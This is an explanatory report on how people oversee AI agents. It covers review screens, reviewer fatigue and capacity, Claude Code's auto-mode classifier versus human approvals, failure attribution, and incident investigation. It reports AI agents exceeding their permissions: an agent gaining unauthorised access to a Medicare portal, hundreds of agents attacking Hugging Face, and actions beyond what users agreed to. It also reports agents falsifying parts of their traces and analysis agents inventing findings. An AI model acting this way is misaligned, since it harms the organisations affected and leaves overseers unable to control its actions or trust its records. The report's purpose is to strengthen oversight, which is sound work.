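A fixed program copies the records in the lowest layer, but a language model decides how to group them and which links to draw. The model can get either wrong, and a false "supports" link could reassure a reviewer as much as a false check mark. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records open for inspection. They ran no study with reviewers and planted no errors, so we don't know whether people catch more mistakes with LEDGER than with a plain trace.

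### The Audit Lab: dividing the work between people and AI

If a language model can draw the links, it can also propose a verdict, which raises the question of what the reviewer should still do. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* using the Audit Lab, a system for testing a shopping assistant by trying to provoke harmful or false answers. AI handled some tasks alone, such as grouping finished reports. It also suggested test messages, pointed out possible failures and drafted the report, but a person made the decisions on these tasks. Only people read the assistant's answers during the test and decided which findings mattered.

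Seventy-one students tested the assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. With help, they counted an average of 14.2% of their attempts as successful, compared with 4.0% without, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But the students judged their own success after seeing the AI's assessment, so the increase could reflect better attacks, more generous counting or both. They rated 43% of attempts as high or critical in severity with help, compared with 14% without.

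The students also changed little of what the AI gave them. The component that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 attempts. In 264 of those, the student recorded the same type of failure as the AI. Of 160 reports that the AI could draft, students submitted 150 unedited. One student admitted spending little time thinking about them.

High agreement could mean that the AI was usually right. Some students credited it with finding safety problems they had overlooked, while others complained that it flagged harmless answers. The students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so they can't always have believed that an attack had worked when they recorded the AI's category. Park and colleagues had no independent experts judge the conversations, so the study measured only how often people kept the AI's output, not whether they detected its errors.

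The students used the suggested messages more actively. They could edit them or write their own, and 38 of the 71 did at least some of the writing themselves. Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think with from help that does part of the thinking for them. Even the first kind has a drawback, as six students said the suggestions had narrowed or shaped their own ideas.

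The team also interviewed four specialists who evaluate AI systems for online commerce. The specialists wanted to know how current and reliable the auditing AI was. When the student and the AI disagreed, the specialists' screen showed both judgments, which is better than a single label that hides the disagreement.

### A screen for rule B

These findings suggest a screen for checking whether the agent misstated the refund policy. For the run of 18 September, it could look like this:

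| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent's message | "You have 30 days from delivery to request a refund", below the customer's question |
| Policy text, beside the message | Full refund clause from policy 15: "14 days from delivery" |
| Facts from other systems | Order database: ordered 16 September. Courier: not yet delivered. Payment service: $0 refunded |
| Missing evidence | No exception from a supervisor on file; approval system working all day |
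| Reviewer's verdict | Violated, not violated or cannot be determined, with the passages she relied on |
| AI's verdict | Hidden until she submits hers |

The screen shows the agent's exact words beside the policy because the violation is a difference between the two texts, and a summary could omit the number that differs. The policy text comes from the shop's own file because the agent's prompt is out of date. The reviewer needs the whole clause, since a later sentence about members or sale items could make the agent's answer right or misleading. If the customer ordered before the policy changed and wrote afterwards, the screen should show both versions.

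Showing facts from other systems, each labeled with its source, helps prevent the mistake in the pizza order, where the participant trusted the log instead of the cart. If the shop wants check marks at all, a program should add them by comparing records from outside the agent, such as the delivery and refund dates.

Missing evidence is listed separately because people rarely notice what isn't there. As with rule A, the entry has to state whether the approval system was working. Otherwise, the lack of an exception would prove little.

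The reviewer gives her verdict before seeing the AI's, so that she has to compare the texts herself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise propose trying cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an AI's answer. After the reviewer submits her verdict, the software shows her the AI's verdict and quotations. If the verdicts differ, she rereads the passages and may change her answer. The software keeps a record of her first answer, so the auditors can count how often she switches to the AI's verdict and how often she is right to switch.

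A reviewer can infer a hidden verdict from the rest of the screen. If she knows that every run in her queue is flagged, she will expect a violation, so the shop should mix flagged and unflagged runs. A language model can still pick out the relevant messages, but it should select every statement about refund terms, whether right or wrong. It may miss one, so the reviewer must be able to open the full conversation with one click. The agent's own summary can stay closed until she has decided.

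None of these studies tested a screen like this, so the shop should compare it with its current screen before relying on it. The shop could prepare 180 runs with known misstatements and 180 sound ones, and split each kind evenly between the two screens, with a similar mix of obvious and subtle errors on each. Neither reviewer should see the same run twice. The auditors would count the misstatements caught, the sound runs wrongly reported and the time taken. They should record confidence separately, since a reviewer can feel more confident without catching more errors.

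## How much a human reviewer can check

The shop's two reviewers can read about 3,000 of the 40,000 runs a month, or 7.5%. This assumes that each run takes four minutes to read and that each reviewer reads for five hours a day on 20 days a month, which gives them 200 hours between them. They spend the rest of their working day on rubrics, disagreements and investigations.

The share they can cover depends heavily on how long each run takes:

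| Minutes per run | Runs read in a month | Share of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 30% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 15% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 3% |
| 20 | 600 | 1.5% |

The shop would need 27 reviewers to read every run at four minutes each. Its two reviewers could cover every run only if they spent 18 seconds on each.

Slower reading also weakens the sampling plan for rule B. If each run took eight minutes, the reviewers could read 1,500. After the 976 flagged runs, they would have time for only 524 unflagged ones instead of about 2,000. The chance that this sample includes at least one of the 20 violations the detector missed would fall from 65% to 24%.

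Assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read 960 words in four minutes. That might be enough for a short refund conversation and a policy clause, with little time left to look up a date or think.

### Traces that take hours to read

Agents that do longer work leave far longer traces. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. The average run had 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is nearly 49,000 words, which would take 3.4 hours just to read. The median run would take about two hours, and the longest tenth would take nearly eight hours or more each. With 200 hours a month, the shop's reviewers could read 59 runs of average length.

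Tool results, mostly the text of web pages, made up three quarters of the tokens. A reviewer who skipped them could finish an average run in under an hour, but she would often miss the evidence she needed. In 77% of the failures, the agent's main error was mishandling what it had found, such as by settling on an answer that met only some of the question's conditions. In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

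The team therefore had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first read the question, the agent's answer, the correct answer and the whole trace. It proposed a few places where the agent might have gone wrong, with a reason and an error category for each. One of four annotators then checked the proposals against the trace. The annotators could move an error to an earlier step, change its category or discard the proposal, and they wrote the final labels themselves.

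This saves a lot of reading, but it risks anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgments towards it. An annotator who starts at message 40 because the model flagged it may not notice that the problem began at message 12. Each run had one annotator, who had already seen the model's proposals, so the labels can't show how often people would have chosen a different step without them.

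The team excluded Opus 4.6 from the models it later tested against these labels. It did test Claude Opus 4.8, which came from the same company and could have benefited from a shared way of judging errors, so it is mildly reassuring that this model scored lower than GPT-5.5. Blind labels would be better evidence, and the team collected some for another part of the project. An independent annotator judged 872 requirements for repairs without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts, and agreed with the grader on 91.6% of them (a kappa of 0.71).

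A reviewer who checked only what a model flagged would often look in the wrong place. In one team's best system, GPT-5.5 audits each run in three ways and a further step settles disagreements. The system found the exact step where the run went wrong in 45% of cases and came within the range annotators accepted in 59%. An organization that uses a model to point reviewers to suspicious messages should hide the pointers on a random tenth of runs and compare the reviewers' labels with those from the other runs.

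### Approving one command at a time

Approval prompts require much less reading than a whole trace, but they arrive constantly and interrupt other work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to require users' approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a language model makes most of these decisions by classifying actions as allowed or blocked.

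Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

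The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

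The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Human review added almost nothing here, although people are often expected to catch what software misses.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This fits with people tiring of prompts, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click "approve" from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group.

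The company has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and published the comparison in a product announcement that also advertises that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. An independent replication would be valuable, although the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a minor design flaw to explain.

The experiment can't settle how the classifier compares with a careful person on difficult cases, because the testers were not protecting their own projects and the commands were clearly dangerous. In ordinary use, the classifier has more trouble when it is unclear whether the user has permitted an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the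 true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the prompt is well placed to know what she agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

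False alarms matter too. In the earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

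### What an approval rate can't prove

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, as with supervisor S-04's approvals. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3 prompts in 100 deserved refusal, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

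It also notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so the same people do object to things they have read. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than either percentage, because the right answer was known in advance.

People also approve bad actions because the prompt doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched the prompts off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside, and the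 user can't spot a problem in that code even by reading the whole prompt.

In the shop, a prompt that reads "Approve refund on order 88213?" would have the same fault. Nobody can judge the supervisor by her approval rate unless she can see the amount, the photograph and any earlier refunds.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A guard, in this case fixed rules and a language model, gives each proposed action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many she has already reviewed:

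reliability at review ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, reaching 70% at the 40th review and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents. With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Under that policy, the guard wrongly allowed some actions without review, but the reviewer was less tired when she checked the rest.

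The same arithmetic applies to refunds. Suppose a supervisor with a capacity of 25 receives 100 refund requests in a day, and 10 of them, evenly spread, are faulty. By Turan's formula, she would catch about 5.6 of the 10. Now suppose a program automatically approves 60 of the requests, including one faulty one. The supervisor sees the other 40, nine of them faulty, and catches about 8.5. If the program instead approved five faulty requests among its 60, she would catch only 4.7, fewer than without the program. Escalating fewer cases therefore helps only if the cases removed are chosen well.

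Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the formula, the two-point drop and the capacity of 25 don't come from experiments with reviewers. If reliability falls steeply enough with each review, it follows mathematically that escalating everything can be worse than escalating some. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and doesn't recover during breaks.

The labels also have limits. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions and judged 83 of them dangerous, a far higher share than most reviewers would see. To find out how much labellers disagree, Turan instructed language models to judge as three personas, a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Real people might agree more or less than that. Turan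 presents the result as a reason to run a study with people, and it supports little more than that.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers, either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a system in which people wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, what it should ask about and what it must never do. Participants with these rules saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond their task than participants with other designs, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 at the prompt. Of their 140 rules, 114 left the decision until the agent asked.

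### When errors are rare

Even a rested reviewer may overlook a violation because she hardly ever sees one. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, the kind of task done by people who screen airport baggage or read medical images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

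*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the change is that they are less willing to report a target.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to it. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, nor did having two people search together. The only remedy that improved detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms.

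The effect doesn't always appear. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy to produce the effect.

The evidence on long watches is harder to apply because experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something over time, use brief signals that then disappear. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening, where the image stays on display until the reader moves on. A trace stays on display too, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can go back, though she can still move on too soon. For agents, the most relevant evidence of a decline over time is Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5%, though it compares different people.

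Violations of rule B are rare, especially in unflagged runs, where they occur only about 0.05% of the time. Reviewers who find nothing in run after run will probably start to read faster and expect fewer violations. The 30% figure doesn't carry over to rule B, though, because the reviewer is comparing a sentence with a policy instead of looking for a shape in a picture. If her screen already shows each statement about refunds beside the policy clause, she has little searching to do and mostly has to judge whether the two agree.

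The shop can still use 30% as an assumed miss rate to test how much its conclusions depend on attentive reviewers. If reviewers find no violations in 2,000 unflagged runs and would notice any violation they read, the detector probably misses no more than about 58 violations a month. If they would overlook 30% of the violations they read, that limit rises to about 84.

The shop already mixes flagged and unflagged runs in one queue to hide the detector's verdict, and mixing them should help here too. About 6% of the runs in the mixed queue contain a violation, so reviewers see one every 16 or 17 runs. In a separate queue of unflagged runs, they would see one in about 2,000.

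Hiding the detector's verdict from reviewers also guards against automation bias. A reviewer who sees a flag may confirm a violation that isn't there, and one who sees no flag may read the run less carefully. The second mistake does more damage to the audit because it hides violations the detector missed.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Fatigue and rarity affect a reviewer within a day or a month. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents also wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their argument has several steps:

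1. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its user can follow, while the user is also trying to get her own work done.
2. Most of what she has to approve is routine, so she stops examining it closely.
3. Because the agent does the work, she practises it less and loses track of what is happening, so she is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.
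4. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of good work and train new models on them, the models may learn to produce fluent, reassuring output that is easy to approve.

The evidence for these steps varies. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the second step. For the third, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation in other fields, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures whether someone who has reviewed agents for a year catches fewer errors than at the start. Mitchell and colleagues describe the fourth step as a potential feedback loop, and it remains a hypothesis.

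Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan of many steps. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Reviewers may well learn which kinds of run deserve attention, and only measurements over time could show whether this makes up for lost practice.

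Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, and several of their own proposals are tools, such as presenting related actions for review as a group. But they argue that an explanation can be wrong or anchor the reviewer's judgment, and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The Microsoft study supports their caution, since its redesigned display raised participants' confidence without helping them catch more errors.

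The most far-reaching objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that current safety frameworks and laws depend on oversight. They also doubt that training on people's preferences can replace oversight, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

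Auto mode suggests instead taking most decisions away from people because software makes better ones. Mitchell and colleagues would accept part of this, since they also want to reserve attention for decisions that need human judgment. But a person who sees only rare, hard cases gets little practice with ordinary ones, which is Bainbridge's irony again. Reid and colleagues recommend that people keep making a share of the decisions themselves. In the shop, each reviewer could handle 20 refund requests a month entirely without the agent, to stay familiar with the policy and with what customers usually ask.

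### Measuring a reviewer

#### Planted errors

The shop can test its reviewers with known errors, just as it could test supervisor S-04. For example, it can edit a sound trace so that the agent quotes the wrong refund period, then put the trace in the queue. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If she catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%, but at four minutes each, 100 tests take nearly seven hours of reading.

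Reid and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers with past cases. People first judge the cases with plenty of time and resources, and the organization then checks what reviewers catch in them under a normal workload. The reviewers must not have seen the cases before, and the auditors must exclude all tests from the month's counts.

Planting many errors makes violations more common, so reviewers may do better during the test than they otherwise would. But planting errors isn't necessarily a good way to improve their work. According to its title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening did not improve sensitivity (the medical term for recall) over having two people read each image.

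#### Double review

When both reviewers read the same runs without seeing each other's labels, the overlap gives an estimate of what they both missed. Suppose they each read the same 100 flagged runs. R-01 finds 15 real violations and R-02 finds 12, including 10 that both find. R-01 therefore caught 10 of R-02's 12, or 83%, and R-02 caught 10 of R-01's 15, or 67%. If they miss violations independently, the total is about:

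15 × 12 / 10 = 18

Together they found 17 violations, so they probably both missed one. The true number may be higher, because subtle violations are hard for both of them to spot, so their misses are not independent. In Anthropic's experiment, people and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands.

Having two reviewers read each run halves the number of runs they can cover. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of violations, the two together catch 91%. Reading 3,000 random runs once would uncover about 10 or 11 of the 15 violations in them, while reading 1,500 runs twice would uncover about 7 of the 7 or 8 there. The shop therefore does better to read most runs once and a random sample twice as a check.

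#### Time per case

Software can automatically record how long a reviewer spends on each run. A very short time is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read everything, since nobody can read a 960-word conversation in 20 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something else. In Microsoft's third study, people spent nearly four minutes on each output and still missed almost half of the wrong ones.

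Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking for changes in review timing. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated runs take no longer than simple ones, the reviewer may be paying less attention. But a reviewer could also speed up because she has become more skilled, so a change in timing is a reason to test her with planted errors before drawing conclusions.

#### Overturn rate

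The overturn rate is the share of a system's verdicts that a reviewer rejects. It is meaningful only if the shop knows roughly how often the system is wrong. The detector for rule B has a precision of 18%, so a good reviewer should overturn about 82% of its flags. If R-02 overturns only half, she is probably confirming false alarms. A low overturn rate would be a bad sign for that detector, but it could be appropriate for the fixed rule that checks rule A.

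A falling rate is ambiguous for the same reason. The reviewer may have become more accepting, or the shop may have improved the detector. The auditors can tell which happened by having someone else label a random sample of the cases she reviewed without seeing her verdicts. This also gives them a second overturn rate, the share of the reviewer's own decisions that fail a closer check.

All these measurements involve watching people at work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it. If the shop paid a bonus for a high overturn rate, its reviewers could earn it by rejecting correct flags. The shop should tell reviewers that it plants errors, and use the results mainly to change workloads, breaks and rubrics.

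### Setting a workload limit

There doesn't seem to be a tested limit on how many agent runs or approval prompts a person can review in a day. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, but they give no number. When the queue exceeds that load, they say the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Turan's capacities of 10, 25 and 50 are settings in a simulation. Anthropic's figure of 50 prompts isn't a safe limit either, because even the testers who got the dangerous command early missed it 83% of the time. The shop's five hours a day and four minutes a run are planning assumptions, and EU law sets no limit on the number of decisions per reviewer.

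People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and probably also after many similar decisions. The evidence is less clear on the size of these effects, which depends on the task, so the shop has to measure them with its own reviewers and runs.

A reviewer who spends four minutes on each run can read 75 runs in five hours. Each day, the shop could randomly assign each reviewer either 50 or 75 runs and plant two errors at random positions among them. Two reviewers working 20 days a month would receive 80 planted errors, about 40 at each workload. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 60% takes about 80 errors at each workload, so the experiment would need two months. Random assignment avoids the weakness in Anthropic's comparison because the same people work under both workloads.

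Suppose the reviewers catch 80% of the errors at 50 runs a day and 60% at 75. Limiting them to 50 a day would reduce their monthly reading from 3,000 runs to 2,000, but they would find about 144 of the month's violations instead of about 109. They could still read all 976 flagged runs. They would have time for only about 1,000 unflagged ones, so the shop would learn less about what its detector misses.

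## Investigating a confirmed problem and testing the fix

On 2 October, reviewer R-02 confirmed that the refund agent had told a customer on 18 September that she had 30 days to request a refund, when the policy gave her 14. The shop told her the correct period the same day. It still has to find out how many other customers received the same wrong answer, what caused it, and whether a fix works. It should settle in advance who is responsible for each step:

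| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the traces | Engineer in charge of log storage | Lead auditor |
| Search past runs | Reviewers | Lead auditor |
| Bound the number affected | Reviewers | Lead auditor |
| Find the cause | Agent's developers, with a reviewer | Lead auditor |
| Notify | Customer service | Manager responsible for customers, with legal advice |
| Correct | Agent's developers | Owner of the refund policy |
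| Test again and close | Reviewers | Lead auditor |

The lead auditor shouldn't report to the team that built the agent. The developers know the agent best, so they should propose the cause and write the fix. But they may share the assumption that led to the error, and they have a reason to prefer a quick, minor explanation. Services Australia, a government agency, shows the risk of letting a team close its own findings. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, an internal audit found in September 2023 that the agency was missing a 30-day legal deadline for assessing data breaches. The agency reported the audit's recommendations as closed the next month, but the federal audit office has not verified that anyone carried them out.

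Someone also needs the authority to stop the harm while the investigation continues. The shop's lead auditor has the software send questions about refund periods to human staff from 2 October until the developers have corrected the agent.

### Preserving the evidence

Before the developers change anything, the engineer copies the traces, the versions of the prompt, policy, model and detector, and the matching records from the payment service and order database. She also suspends routine deletion. The copy should include successful runs for comparison. The shop should also keep the old version of the agent working, because investigators can confirm some causes only by running it again.

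### Searching past runs

The investigators should first work out which runs could have been affected, because searching for the wording of the first confirmed case finds only errors that look like it. Suppose the shop lets customers who ordered before 15 September keep the old 30-day period, so the agent's answer was wrong only for later orders. The agent completed about 24,000 runs between 15 September and 2 October, and 2,105 of them concerned these later orders.

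A search of those 2,105 runs finds 105 in which the agent described the refund period. The reviewers read all 105 and confirm 96 misstatements. They also read a random 300 of the other 2,000 and find none, so by the rule of three the search probably missed at most 20. The total is therefore between 96 and about 116. The reading takes about 27 hours. If they had drawn the 300 from all the remaining runs instead, they could not have ruled out about 240 missed cases.

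The search should also cover the time before the first known case, and may uncover different problems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered this in a review of past activity, which it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unintended actions by its agents.

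### METR's investigation of 1,200 agents

OpenAI also invited outside investigators to study the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the access given to two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

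They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

The investigators started with about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 traces from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 traces. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the trace in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the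 board.

Most traces were very long, often many millions of tokens. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person would need about 52 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search for patterns and select excerpts, which people then inspected. People also spot-checked the agents' conclusions. But the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators had to trust much of it without checking.

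The investigators caught some serious mistakes by the agents doing the analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of traces. These agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which may have made their summaries too charitable. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in the model's work but couldn't rule it out.

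Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the traces, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI had restricted access to the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't test how it behaved under other conditions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both questions, which could take weeks or months.

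The investigators also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission shows that an outside investigator can still depend on the company under investigation.

### Finding the cause

The cause of a bad decision may lie in the model, the prompt, a tool, the policy or the data:

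| Possible cause | What would suggest it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Errors begin with a new release, under the same prompt | Run the same cases on both releases |
| Prompt | Errors begin with a new prompt, or the prompt contradicts the policy | Run the same cases with both prompts |
| Tool | A tool returns an error or an empty result | Repeat the call on a test copy with the stored arguments |
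| Policy | Careful reviewers disagree about what a clause requires | Ask the policy's owner |
| Data | The tool works, but the database contains a wrong date | Compare it with the courier's records |

In the conversation of 18 September, the first visible error is the message in which the agent promised 30 days. But the agent was following prompt 31, which nobody had updated when the policy changed. That omission doesn't appear in any step of the trace, so an investigator who looked only for a faulty step would blame the agent.

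#### Asking a model for the faulty step

Reading long traces to find where a run went wrong is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the trace of a failed run and predicts which step caused the failure and, if several agents took part, which agent took that step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025) introduced the task along with Who&When, a benchmark of labelled failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents.

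Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well recent models identify the agent and step responsible for a failure in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On short runs, which averaged 9 steps, the best model named the right step 52.4% of the time. On runs averaging 29 steps, the best result was 39.3%. Naming the right agent was easier, and the best result on the longer runs was 82.1%. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 longer ones, so small differences between models mean little.

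Early causes can be especially hard to find. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well somewhat older models could find the decisive steps in 220 failures. In one of the three systems studied, the models found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. The researchers suggest that a bad plan or assumption may cause no visible trouble until much later. Across all three systems, accuracy was higher with full traces (30%) than with only the agents' outputs (17%).

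The first error may not be the decisive one if a later step could have caught it. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose the agent misreads a price and requests a $240 refund on a $180 order, and the supervisor, whose job is to compare the two amounts, approves it. The agent made the first error, but the approval is the decisive step by this definition.

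People disagree about causes too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. The paper argues that benchmarks with one correct answer therefore make models look worse than they are. This is a fair criticism of the scores, but the disagreement is also a reason not to accept a single step as the cause just because a model or an expert has named it.

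#### Testing a cause by replay

The evidence for a suspected cause is stronger if changing it changes the result. *DoVer* (2025) describes a method that edits the suspected step, runs the agent again from there and compares the outcomes. *VERSE* (2026) reports that a trace is a much better guide to what kind of failure occurred than to which step caused it, and concludes that locating the step requires running the agent again.

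One successful rerun proves little, because agents behave somewhat randomly and may succeed on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They used a simulated retailer whose agents issue refunds and cancel orders. For each failed run, another model chose a step and proposed a different action. The software restored the retailer's records to their state just before that step, took the new action and let the original agent continue five times. It then did the same with the original action:

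causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent refunded a customer for late deliveries but failed to send a complete email. Seven of the 13 models tested proposed a corrected email. The agent succeeded in all five continuations after the corrected email, compared with one of five after the original, which gives a causal repair score of 80 percentage points. Another model instead changed the amount of the last refund. The agent succeeded in none of the five continuations after that change, compared with three of five after the original refund, which gives a score of −60 percentage points.

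Over 62 failures, the best model averaged 51.3 points. As a placebo, the researchers replayed the original action at a random step, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, they could have mistakenly attributed those successes to a diagnosis.

Canale and Soulis note that changing an action can repair a run even when the failure began elsewhere. In the shop, replacing "30 days" with "14 days" in the agent's message would fix the conversation of 18 September, but the prompt would still be wrong for the next customer.

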